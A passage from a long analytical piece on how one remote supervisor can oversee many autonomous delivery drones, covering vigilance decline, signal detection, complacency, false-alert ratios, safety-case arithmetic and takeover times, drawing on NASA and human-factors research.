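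The working group is trying to deal with this by simulating how exceptions pile up. It has sorted the exceptions by seven characteristics and, according to Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* (2026), wants companies to be able to run a scenario thousands of times before applying for FAA certification. The results will depend on the exception rates entered, which are hard to know for a new aircraft.

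Counting only exceptions has another problem: a fault has to raise an alert before it can join the queue. If the drifting drone's symbol stays on its route, nothing will prompt the supervisor to look at it, and a supervisor who checks the aircraft in turn will check each one less often as the fleet grows. The inspection experiment cannot show how much this matters, because Xu and colleagues increased the number of satellite failures along with the number of drones, and either change could explain why the pilots lost track.

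### From four aircraft to ten

Researchers at Langley and the Florida Institute of Technology have suggested that the number of aircraft matters in itself. In a paper quoted by Aerospace America, they wrote that "scaling from 4 to 10 vehicles would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new interface. Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who heard them present the paper, took this as the first practical indication of how many aircraft one remote supervisor should have, and concluded that more than four would be a problem.

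The finding about ten vehicles is weak evidence for a maximum of four, because it rests on what operators said when they looked at static mock-ups of the screens. They worried about the amount of information and expected to pay less attention to each part of the display, but they did not supervise ten aircraft, so nobody measured missed alerts or late responses. The team flew five real drones at once, but each had its own supervisor. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the results may not apply to every type of operation. The operators' comments are still a good reason to redesign the screens before adding aircraft.

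Estimates from other work vary just as widely. Chancey and Politowicz list experiments that put the limit anywhere from two aircraft to twelve missiles per operator. They also list a Zipline operation with 24 drones. Direct measurements of delay would be more useful than another estimate of the limit. In July 2026, AIN (2026) reported that NASA and the air-taxi developer Wisk had simulated one supervisor handling three aircraft while talking directly to air traffic controllers. According to AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*, they recorded response times and task delays, which a queueing model must represent accurately.

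## Noticing a rare failure after hours of normal flight

When a drone fails without setting off an alert, the supervisor has to spot the fault on a screen that may have looked normal for hours. Psychologists call this kind of watching vigilance and have studied it since the 1940s.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that revealed German submarines. Though well trained and highly motivated, they missed more blips the longer they watched. At the Royal Air Force's request, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory. In his Clock Test, a pointer moved round a dial in regular steps, and the subject had to report an occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, published by National Academies Press, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the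 first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

Researchers have since found the same pattern, which they call the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. A supervisor could therefore undergo the full decline within the first hour of a shift.

Mackworth also tested remedies. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a company is unlikely to solve the problem by telling its supervisors to concentrate.

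### Seeing less or reporting less

A person who misses a signal may not have seen it, or may have seen something odd and decided it wasn't worth reporting. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two cases. It assumes that a display always gives the observer some impression of how wrong things look, and that this impression varies at random but is stronger on average when there is a fault. The observer reports a fault when the impression passes a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions with and without a fault, measured in standard deviations.

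If d′ is 2 and the criterion lies halfway between the two averages, the observer catches 84 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm in 16 per cent of normal cases. Raising the criterion by one standard deviation reduces detections to 50 per cent and false alarms to about 2 per cent, although the observer can still tell faults from normal cases just as well.

Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether people become less sensitive to targets during a watch or adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them. See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions in 1995 and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that false alarms in many modern experiments are already close to zero. They can't fall much further, so a stricter criterion shows up only as missed targets and looks like lost sensitivity. People may also simply stop attending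 for a while. Román-Caballero and colleagues reanalysed a large set of results in 2022 and found evidence for such lapses instead of the loss of sensitivity that earlier analysts had reported.

The remedy depends on why supervisors miss failures. A clearer display makes faults easier to tell from normal flight. If supervisors report a fault only when they are very sure of it, reducing the burden of reporting should make them willing to report on weaker evidence. This gives companies another reason not to make supervisors justify every cancelled delivery. Neither a clearer display nor easier reporting helps much when the supervisor isn't looking at the screen.

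### Rare targets

The prevalence effect is separate from the vigilance decrement. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a watch. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, subjects saw a row of six disks every two seconds and looked for rows with one slightly larger disk. Between 2 and 36 per cent of rows had one, depending on the condition. *The vigilance decrement* reports that subjects caught a larger share of the targets when targets were common, but also raised more false alarms.

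Some of this is reasonable behaviour. An observer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and who counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, should set the criterion above the halfway point by

ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

standard deviations, where p is the share of cases that contain a fault. With d′ at 2, this observer would catch 76 per cent of faults when p is 36 per cent, but only 17 per cent when p is 2 per cent.

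Drone failures may be far rarer than that. If anomalies occur once per 1,000 flight hours and each flight lasts 20 minutes, one flight in 3,000 has an anomaly, and the same observer would catch almost none of them. But a missed failure is much worse than a false alarm. If it is 3,000 times worse, the best criterion moves back to the halfway point and the observer again catches 84 per cent. At the busiest hub in the FAA's review, with 1,150 deliveries a day, the 16 per cent false-alarm rate would then produce more than 180 needless interventions a day, while a real fault would occur only once every two or three days.

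A drone far from its route is easier to recognise than these figures assume, while a subtle fault may be harder. Either way, a supervisor who almost never sees a real failure has good statistical reason to assume the next odd movement is harmless.

### Too much effort or too little to do

*Psychophysiological investigation of vigilance decrement* (Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues, 2008) compares the two main explanations for the decline in vigilance during a watch. The first is that the task offers so little work that people become underaroused and pay less attention. The second is that watching is hard work, and people lose the capacity to keep it up.

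In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) measured how much mental workload and stress people felt during two kinds of vigilance task. They attributed the decline in vigilance to the effort of paying attention, although mindlessness is the more intuitive explanation because watching a quiet screen looks easy. Helton and Russell (2015) explain that on this theory people run short of specific mental resources for controlling attention, not willpower in general.

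*Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) describes theories in which bored people work out how often anything happens and then think about something more rewarding. New subjects need time to learn the rate, which could explain why their performance declines gradually. An experienced supervisor would already know it and could start daydreaming as soon as the shift began.

If supervisors fail because they have too little to do, giving each of them a few more aircraft might help, but if watching exhausts them, more aircraft should make things worse.

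Experiments with several displays support both predictions. In one, the performance of people watching three displays at once declined from the first signal. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout. In later work cited by National Academies Press, extra mental demand helped only up to a fairly low level, after which performance dropped and the decline returned.

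Molloy and Parasuraman studied something closer to a drone supervisor's problem in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). Their participants watched for one automation failure in a 30-minute session. One group monitored a simulated aircraft's engines while steering and managing fuel, another only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual task. In the busiest group and the simple-task group, more people caught the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10. Those who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late. This fits the idea that people monitor best with a moderate workload, although the sessions were much shorter than a work shift.

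### Four hours with four vehicles

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) examined what people do when they have very little work for four hours. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a master's thesis from the same laboratory, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment.

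Thirty people each supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The software planned the routes and prompted the person for input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, and only one new target became available each hour. Participants sat three to a room with snacks, magazines, their phones and a second screen with internet access, while cameras recorded where they directed their attention.

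On average, participants gave the task their full attention 34 per cent of the time, watched while also doing something else, such as eating, for 22 per cent, and ignored it for 44 per cent. The time individuals spent ignoring it ranged from 7 to 79 per cent of the session. Full attention fell from hour to hour until the third and then levelled off.

Boredom also led people to create work. The task required less than 2 per cent of their time, but they were busy for about 11 per cent of the session, mostly because they ordered extra searches and revised plans unnecessarily. This helped them find targets and destroy hostile ones, but it interfered with the software's tracking. A bored supervisor may therefore do harm by intervening when aircraft are flying well.

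The person who performed best paid full attention 75 per cent of the time. The runner-up spent about two hours in a political argument with his back to the screen, but turned round to check it 42 times an hour. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently.

That worked because a target, once available, could still be found an hour later. Forty-two checks an hour means one every 86 seconds. The drone drifting towards a crane would hit it after 40 seconds, and its supervisor needed 30 seconds to understand the fault and send a command. So even if the drift showed clearly on the map, the supervisor would have to look within the first 10 seconds. With brief checks at even intervals, the chance of looking in time is about 12 per cent.

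The average of 44 per cent is not typical of everyone. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, put nine MIT students through two four-hour sessions of a similar task and found that they ignored the task only 12 per cent of the time. Periodic chimes meant to bring back wandering attention gave no overall benefit, and some participants wondered why the system was prompting them when they were already watching. The chimes did seem to help the most distracted student, but one person is weak evidence. Participants were also less fully attentive in the second session than in the first, and several explained that they no longer needed to watch as much to feel that things were going well. Attention might fall further over the hundreds of such sessions that a professional supervisor may work.

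### Airline pilots who missed a quarter of their callouts

Experience and professional training do not remove the problem. Casner and Schooler tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a full-motion simulator. While a colleague flew, each pilot had to announce when the aircraft was approaching or leaving an assigned altitude, a routine part of the job. The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25 per cent, and only one pilot made them all.

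The pilots' performance did not decline over watches that averaged 16.5 minutes. They seldom watched for more than a few minutes without interruption, because they also had to talk on the radio and operate equipment. These tasks broke up the monotony but also caused pilots to miss callouts. Pilots made 82 per cent of callouts when they were only monitoring and 42 per cent when they were doing something else at the moment a callout was due.

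A supervisor with many aircraft faces the same conflict. If the pilots' figures applied, a supervisor who spent 10 per cent of the time handling alerts would notice about 78 per cent of comparable events on the other aircraft, falling to about 54 per cent if alerts took up 70 per cent of the time. The figures for drones could be quite different, but work on one aircraft takes attention from the rest even when the queue is short.

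Casner and Schooler also asked the pilots what they were thinking about roughly every two minutes. In 36 per cent of cases, their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight. Being in charge made a difference even when the automation was flying. Pilots in the flying role reported unrelated thoughts 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for those in the monitoring role. A remote supervisor's job is closer to the monitoring role.

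The pilots were good at choosing when to daydream. During the approach to the airport, they fitted 84 per cent of their unrelated thoughts into the gaps between callouts, and daydreaming was not associated with more missed callouts. During the earlier descent there were few gaps, and they missed more callouts. They could time their daydreaming because they knew when the next callout was likely. Drone faults don't follow a schedule, so a supervisor can't know when it is safe to daydream.

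### What a higher ratio does to rarity

A supervisor who watches more aircraft sees failures more often. If each aircraft averages one anomaly per 1,000 flight hours and N aircraft are always in the air, the supervisor will face one about every 1,000/N hours. That is 1,000 hours (125 eight-hour shifts) for one aircraft and 20 hours (two and a half shifts) for 50.

But the supervisor also takes longer to check the whole fleet. Suppose each check takes three seconds and the anomaly is a sudden drift that the supervisor must see within 10 seconds. The table is based on an assumed 1,800 hours of watching a year.

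| Aircraft | Hours of watching per anomaly | Anomalies per year | Time to check the whole fleet | Share checked in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.8 | 3 s | 100% |
| 10 | 100 | 18 | 30 s | 33% |
| 50 | 20 | 90 | 150 s | 7% |

With 10 aircraft, the supervisor looks at the right one in time for 6 of 18 anomalies a year, and with 50 aircraft, for 6 of 90. Once a round of checks takes longer than 10 seconds, adding aircraft reduces the chance of seeing each anomaly in time by the same factor as it increases the number of anomalies, so it adds only failures that nobody sees in time. Practice can't make up for this, because it doesn't help a supervisor notice a problem on a drone they haven't looked at. Someone watching a single aircraft would catch a larger share of anomalies than the supervisor of 50, even if boredom made them miss nine in ten.

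The result is much better for slow faults. If a battery drains abnormally over ten minutes, the supervisor of 50 aircraft checks that drone about four times before it is too late. Greater familiarity with failures could also help here. National Academies Press reports that people detect signals faster and more accurately when signals are frequent, and that people who first train with frequent signals perform better even after signals become rare. This is one reason to insert test failures into normal work.

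A higher ratio of aircraft to supervisors, however, makes failures more frequent per hour but not per flight. One flight in 3,000 has an anomaly whether the supervisor watches one aircraft or 50. With 20-minute flights, a supervisor of 50 drones sees about 150 normal flights an hour instead of three. In laboratory tasks, people are slower and less accurate at finding abnormal events when normal events come faster, even when the proportion of abnormal events stays the same. More frequent failures and a faster stream of normal flights therefore have opposite effects on detection, and we can't tell from arithmetic alone which effect is larger for a real supervisor.

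### From the laboratory to the operations centre

Researchers disagree about how much vigilance declines outside the laboratory. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes the psychologist Peter Hancock's argument that typical laboratory displays cause the decline by boring people and taking away their sense of control, which a real workplace need not do. Joel Warm and colleagues had argued in 1996 that automation makes the decline more likely because it turns active operators into monitors, however good the display. An experiment with uncrewed aircraft by Warm's group found a decline in vigilance.

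Real work differs from the Clock Test in ways that should help. Supervisors can take breaks, and even short ones may be enough. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. A drone that leaves its route also stays off it until it is corrected, whereas the pointer's double step lasted only a moment. And a supervisor knows that people could get hurt. High stakes are not complete protection, however, because the wartime radar operators faced them too. Casner and Schooler recall that four pilots were in the cockpit of the airliner that crashed at San Francisco in 2013, and none noticed that it had slowed to an unsafe speed.

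Other differences make the real job harder. In many classic experiments, participants saw about 30 signals an hour. A supervisor of 50 drones with one anomaly every 20 hours sees one six-hundredth as many. Shifts are also longer than most experiments. According to MIT News, operators of the US Air Force's Predator drone may work up to 12 hours and spend most of that time watching and waiting.

The biggest difference is that drone companies use alarms to tell the supervisor where to look, and a supervisor can hear an alarm while looking elsewhere. For faults that trigger an alarm, the vigilance decrement matters much less, and high ratios of aircraft to supervisors are far easier to defend. Supervisors can still miss changes that the software doesn't flag, as participants in Oregon State University's trial with Wing missed changes in the weather.

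Better alarms also make the failures they miss rarer. If alarms catch 95 per cent of anomalies, one silent failure remains per 20,000 flight hours. A supervisor of 50 aircraft encounters one every 400 hours, and a supervisor of 10 every 2,000 hours, which is more than a year of work. If the alarms improve to 99 per cent, the supervisor of 50 also waits 2,000 hours, and so loses most of the benefit of seeing frequent failures while still having 50 aircraft to check.

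Subjects in the Clock Test knew exactly what they were looking for, but a supervisor watching for silent failures usually doesn't, because engineers could have built an alarm for a failure they knew how to recognize.

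## Why reliable automation is checked less

A supervisor who has watched a thousand drones land safely has less reason than a beginner to look closely at the next one. Human-factors researchers call it complacency when past success leads someone to check automation less than its real failure rate warrants. This differs from the vigilance decrement, which affects people who are still trying to watch the screen. A complacent supervisor may be alert and working hard on something else.

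### What a check is worth

Looking at one aircraft takes a few seconds that the supervisor could spend on another. The look is worthwhile if

p × s × L > c

where p is the chance that the aircraft has developed a silent fault since the last look, s is the chance that looking now will save it, L is the loss this would prevent, and c is the value of whatever else the supervisor could have done with the time.

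Suppose alarms catch 95 per cent of faults and miss one every 20,000 flight hours. If the supervisor looks at each aircraft once a minute, the chance that a missed fault has begun since the last look is 1 in 1.2 million. If looking then saves the aircraft half the time and a crash costs $100,000, each look is worth about 4 cents. Three seconds of a supervisor paid $40 an hour cost about 3 cents, so the look is only just worthwhile. If the alarms improve to catch 99 per cent of faults, each look is worth less than a cent, and a sensible supervisor would look less often.

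Checking reliable automation less can therefore be reasonable, but it is a mistake when the supervisor underestimates the loss or the chance of a fault. A crash that kills someone might cost $10 million, which would make each look worth 83 cents even with the better alarms. Supervisors can easily give too much weight to the effort of checking, because they make that effort themselves while most of the loss would fall on someone else.

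The chance of a fault is harder to judge, because supervisors learn it mainly from what they have seen. After n flights without a failure, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A supervisor of 50 drones on 20-minute flights sees 1,000 flights in less than seven hours. If none fails, the supervisor can rule out, with that confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 333. If the true rate were 1 in 3,000, the supervisor would have a 72 per cent chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 flights. A shift without failures is weak evidence about rare failures, even though it feels strong, and weaker evidence about how the fleet will behave after a software update or in the first winter storm.

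A missed failure doesn't prove that the supervisor was complacent. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who objected in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect a signal. Even someone who checks 50 aircraft in turn without pausing will usually reach the affected one too late to stop a sudden drift. To call that person complacent, an investigator would have to show that there was a better way to divide attention.

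*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compares how people monitored with the best strategy, using a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. This best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, but people whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty.

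### Steady and varying automation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

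After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. The constant condition included automation with consistently low reliability, so high reliability alone doesn't explain the result. People also seem to check less once they think they know how the automation behaves.

When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. This fits the idea that complacency is a way of dividing attention, since a person with nothing else to do loses little by checking. A company therefore can't cure complacency just by keeping its supervisors busy. Extra work may relieve boredom, but it also gives them a reason to stop checking whatever seems to be going well.

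Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed later research and found complacency in experts as well as beginners, which simple practice did not remove. A drone supervisor also has much longer to become complacent than participants in the 1993 study did, since hundreds of hours may pass between silent faults.

### Better routine work, worse recovery

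Automated systems differ in how much of the job they do as well as in how often they fail. Researchers divide the job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. If a drone's battery is failing, software might show the remaining charge, work out that the drone can't reach its dock, choose a landing site and land the drone. The degree of automation rises as the software handles more stages and leaves less to the person at each one.

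In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend the view that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a meta-analysis they and others published in 2014, which covered 18 experiments.

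Few of the original experiments reported how large their effects were, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated how closely the ranks for automation and performance agreed. A value of +1 means performance improved with every increase in automation, −1 means it got worse with every increase, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship. The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation had broken down and people had to do the task themselves. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (average −0.29), though four of the eleven experiments that measured it found no effect and two found an improvement.

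The harm seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Six experiments compared automation on either side of that boundary. The average for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, a large figure, but only two of the six had measured it. One plausible explanation is that people have to keep track of the situation when they choose actions themselves, but not when the software chooses for them.

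Delivery drones are already past this boundary, since the software chooses most actions and carries them out. The experiments don't directly show how well their supervisors would cope, because these supervisors have no joystick and never have to fly the aircraft by hand. But they still need to know what an aircraft was doing to choose between landing it and sending it back to base, and the meta-analysis suggests that people with more automation tend to know less about that.

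### Nuclear operators who did not show the trade-off

Most participants in those 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had licensed nuclear operating crews carry out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation in a full-scope power plant simulator. Situation awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with a failure, and advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

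Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The failure was a valve that stuck open, while the software that guided crews through the procedure worked correctly. Such software might well improve crews' response to a stuck valve. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine work and failures. The experimenters tested awareness by asking operators which readings were important, which a trained operator may know without knowing the current readings. With only eight crews, the experiment could have missed a real difference. The operators reported more problems with being out of the loop as automation increased.

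The experimenters added data from two more scenarios to increase the statistical power and still found no significant effect on response time or task performance. The objection about the valve is harder to answer, and it matters for drones. A failing battery that the software reports correctly is like the stuck valve, so the nuclear result gives some reason to think that extensive automation need not make people worse at handling it. But the experiment did not test failures of the automation itself, such as a drone following a false position towards a crane.

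Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the lumberjack effect applies to real work. The nuclear experiment also differs from one person supervising many machines, because a nuclear crew looks after one plant together and its members can question one another's understanding of what is happening.

### Ten false alerts for each real one

A fleet that seldom fails can still produce many alerts. If ten are false for each real one, only about 9 per cent of alerts are real. Even an accurate alarm can produce this ratio. Suppose one flight in 3,000 has an anomaly and the alarm detects 95 per cent of anomalies. One false alert per 316 flights is then enough to produce ten false alerts for each real one, even though the alarm stays silent on 99.7 per cent of normal flights.

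A supervisor of 50 drones would get about four alerts in an eight-hour shift, and about one real alert every 21 hours. The chance that a new supervisor's first ten alerts are all false is 39 per cent. Someone who dismisses every alert will be right 91 per cent of the time and will spend no time investigating.

Dismissing the alerts is still a bad policy if missing a real one does more than ten times as much harm as responding to a false one. Losing an aircraft is surely more than ten times as bad as cancelling a delivery. But the supervisor sees the disruption from false alerts every shift and may never have seen a crash.

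Air traffic controllers have worked with ratios like this. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008) that 91 per cent of minimum-altitude warnings in US en route control were unnecessary, or about ten for every necessary one. For alerts about aircraft getting too close to each other, the estimate was 62 per cent. They based these estimates on how long alerts lasted and on how often and when controllers responded.

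Controllers don't seem to have become careless as a result, at least with alerts about converging aircraft. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks and controllers' behaviour around 495 such alerts, of which 45 per cent were false. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but there was no evidence that controllers there ignored real alerts or responded to them later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so a missing response can be a sign of good work. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, which analysed automation data, found that controllers didn't respond to most alerts, but that alone doesn't show they were careless.

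This is good evidence that false alerts don't inevitably teach people to ignore real ones. It is weaker evidence about drone supervisors, because the controllers already had their own picture of the traffic and could compare each alert with it. When a conflict was hard to visualise, they relied more on the alerting system but were less likely to do what it indicated. A supervisor of 50 drones who looks at an aircraft only when it raises an alert has no independent picture to compare it with. The false-alert rate in the study was also about half that in the ten-to-one example.

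Student pilots behaved differently from the controllers. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), the students did a tracking task similar to flying while a display warned them of nearby traffic. As false alerts became more common, the students followed the alerts less and did better at the tracking task. They may have been putting their attention where it seemed more useful.

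### Silence and noise

Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means assuming that all is well when it is silent. In principle, compliance should depend on how many of the alerts are real, and reliance on how often the alarm misses a problem.

A long period without missed failures increases reliance: the supervisor stops looking at aircraft that haven't raised an alert, and so misses the rare fault that doesn't trigger one. False alerts reduce compliance, so the supervisor responds to alerts late or not at all, even when the alert is correct. Both problems can affect the same supervisor at once.

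The two effects are not entirely separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, examined whether false alarms do more harm than misses. Missed failures made operators check the underlying data more often, which took attention from their other tasks. False alarms can damage both compliance and reliance, since people who stop believing an alarm may also stop assuming that all is well when it is silent. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked where people looked while they flew a simulated drone with no automatic monitor, a perfect one, or one that was 60 per cent reliable and prone to either false alerts or misses. The results broadly fitted the distinction between compliance and reliance.

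Changing the alarm's threshold, like shifting a human observer's criterion, reduces missed faults only by increasing false alerts, or the reverse. Reducing both requires an alarm that better distinguishes faults from normal flight, but as the alarm improves, the supervisor has less reason to check an aircraft that hasn't triggered it.

### The record behind a higher ratio

Companies that want to assign more aircraft to each supervisor point to their safety record, but that record comes from software and supervisors working together at the old ratio. A better record strengthens their case for a higher ratio while also giving supervisors less reason to check the software.

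Suppose a company flies 300,000 deliveries with one supervisor for every ten aircraft, and 100 flights have a dangerous anomaly. The software resolves 90 of them, the supervisors save 8 of the remaining 10 aircraft, and 2 crash, which is one crash per 150,000 flights. The company then improves the software to resolve 99 out of 100 anomalies and applies for permission to assign 50 aircraft to each supervisor. If the supervisors still saved 80 per cent of the remaining aircraft, there would be one crash per 1.5 million flights. If they saved only 20 per cent, because they checked less and had more aircraft to check, there would be one per 375,000.

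The fleet would still be two and a half times as safe as before, which is a real argument for approving the change. But it would be four times as dangerous as the company claimed in its application. The company might not find out for a long time, because even at the worse rate it would have a 45 per cent chance of flying another 300,000 deliveries without a crash. It could then use that record to apply for an even higher ratio.

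A regulator could approve the operation based on the software alone. But the record can't justify counting the supervisor as a second safeguard that works as well as it did when failures were more common and each person supervised fewer aircraft.

### Multiplying machine and human failure rates

A safety case is the documented argument that an operation is safe enough. Suppose a company states in its safety case that the software fails to deal with a dangerous fault on 1 flight in 100,000, and that supervisors miss 10 per cent of faults in tests. The company multiplies the two rates and concludes that it will lose an aircraft on 1 flight in a million.

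This is correct only if the supervisor is no more likely to miss a fault when the software has failed to deal with it. The general formula is

P(both fail) = P(software fails) × P(supervisor fails, given that the software has failed)

The last term can be much higher than 10 per cent. The software and the supervisor may depend on the same sensor, so an error in it can mislead both. Suppose half of the software's failures leave the screen looking normal, and the supervisor misses all of those and 10 per cent of the rest. The supervisor then misses 55 per cent of all failures. If complacency causes the supervisor to miss 40 per cent of the visible failures instead, the total rises to 70 per cent.

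| Assumption | Software failures that the supervisor misses | Aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|
| Human and machine fail independently | 10% | 1 per 1,000,000 flights |
| Half of the failures don't show on the screen | 55% | 1 per 182,000 flights |
| The supervisor also misses 40% of visible failures | 70% | 1 per 143,000 flights |

A hub with 1,150 deliveries a day would lose about one aircraft every 29 months under the first line and about three a year under the last. Most of the difference comes from the shared sensor, so in this example a separate source of position data would prevent more losses than a more attentive supervisor.

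Dependence can also work in the supervisor's favour. A person might easily recognise some situations that confuse the software, such as smoke from a house fire. The supervisor could then do better on the software's failures than on an average fault. But this requires information that the software lacks or can't interpret, and a supervisor with no camera feed has little of it.

Adding a second supervisor doesn't justify multiplying by another 10 per cent, because both people may see the same misleading screen and each may assume the other is checking. Parasuraman and Manzey report that automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice or miss problems the automation doesn't flag, affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

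Multiplication is legitimate if the human miss rate is measured on faults that the software fails to handle, at the proposed ratio, among supervisors who have grown used to the system. Even if supervisors caught every fault, a test would need 29 of them to show with 95 per cent confidence that supervisors miss no more than 10 per cent. If one person watching 50 aircraft met a silent fault every 400 hours, reaching 29 would take 11,600 hours, or more than six years of work.

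## Takeover time compared with the time an emergency allows

A supervisor who catches a fault can still lose the aircraft by acting too late. Takeover time is the time from the first sign of a problem to an effective human action. The time budget runs from the same sign to the moment after which nothing can prevent harm. The supervisor can save the aircraft only if

time to notice + wait for attention + time to rebuild situation awareness + time to decide + time to take effect < time budget

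The time to notice starts when the sign appears, whether or not anyone is looking. The wait is the time the problem spends in the supervisor's queue. The supervisor then has to find out what the aircraft was doing and what has gone wrong, choose an action and enter the command. The last term is the time it takes for the command to reach the aircraft and for the aircraft to respond. In a head-on encounter, the available time ends at impact, so the response includes the whole avoidance manoeuvre.

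In the crane example, noticing, understanding and deciding took 45 seconds when only 40 were available, but those times were assumed. NASA has timed some of these steps in simulators with military drone pilots.

### Responses to traffic alerts

The NASA experiments timed pilots' responses when detect-and-avoid software warned of another aircraft. The pilots had to stay "well clear" of it, a wider margin than avoiding a collision requires. *Piloted "Well Clear" Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance* (Mueller, Santiago and Watza, 2016) treats two aircraft as too close if they are within 450 feet vertically and 4,000 feet horizontally, or will be in about 35 seconds. A yellow alert sounded up to 75 seconds before the aircraft would be too close, and a red alert 25 seconds before.

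*A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Monk, Rorie and colleagues, reports the experiment most relevant to supervision ratios. Fifteen pilots each flew three 40-minute missions, with one, three and five simulated large drones. Each mission included six traffic conflicts. In each conflict, the pilot heard an alarm, selected the affected drone if it wasn't already on the main display, chose a new heading or altitude and sent it.

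| | 1 drone | 3 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from alert to first command | 12.1 s | 15.0 s | 15.2 s |
| Conflicts in which the aircraft came too close | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Average overstay at a target, with no alarm | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |

Pilots took about 10 seconds to respond to red alerts and 18 to yellow ones. When only one drone was in danger, the number of drones made no significant difference. Selecting a different drone added 2 to 3 seconds.

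When two drones were in danger at once, pilots usually dealt first with the one already on the main display. They sent the other its first command after 30 seconds on average, compared with 15 seconds when only one drone was in danger. Most of the extra 15 seconds passed before the pilot turned to the second drone. Some pilots didn't know about the second conflict until its alert turned red and sounded again.

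These results are good evidence that one person can handle traffic alerts for five drones. Aircraft came too close three times, only once because the pilot responded late. The other two times, the pilot avoided the other aircraft but turned back too soon. But the pilots had plenty of time to respond, and they met a conflict about every seven minutes, so they had good reason to expect the next one. A delivery supervisor whose attention has drifted during a quiet week would probably take longer than 15 seconds, because a hazard after a quiet period suddenly increases the workload, as *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) points out.

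The last line of the table covers a task without an alarm. Pilots had to keep each drone circling over a target for four or five minutes and then send it on. Each drone had a stopwatch on the screen, but nothing sounded when the time was up. With one drone, pilots overstayed by an average of 16 seconds, about as long as it took to enter a command and call air traffic control, so they were evidently watching the clock. With five drones, they overstayed by more than three and a half minutes. An overstay did no harm, and pilots may sensibly have left this task until last. Still, a silent fault prompts a supervisor no more than the stopwatch did, and the average response time to alarms doesn't measure how long it would take to notice such a fault.

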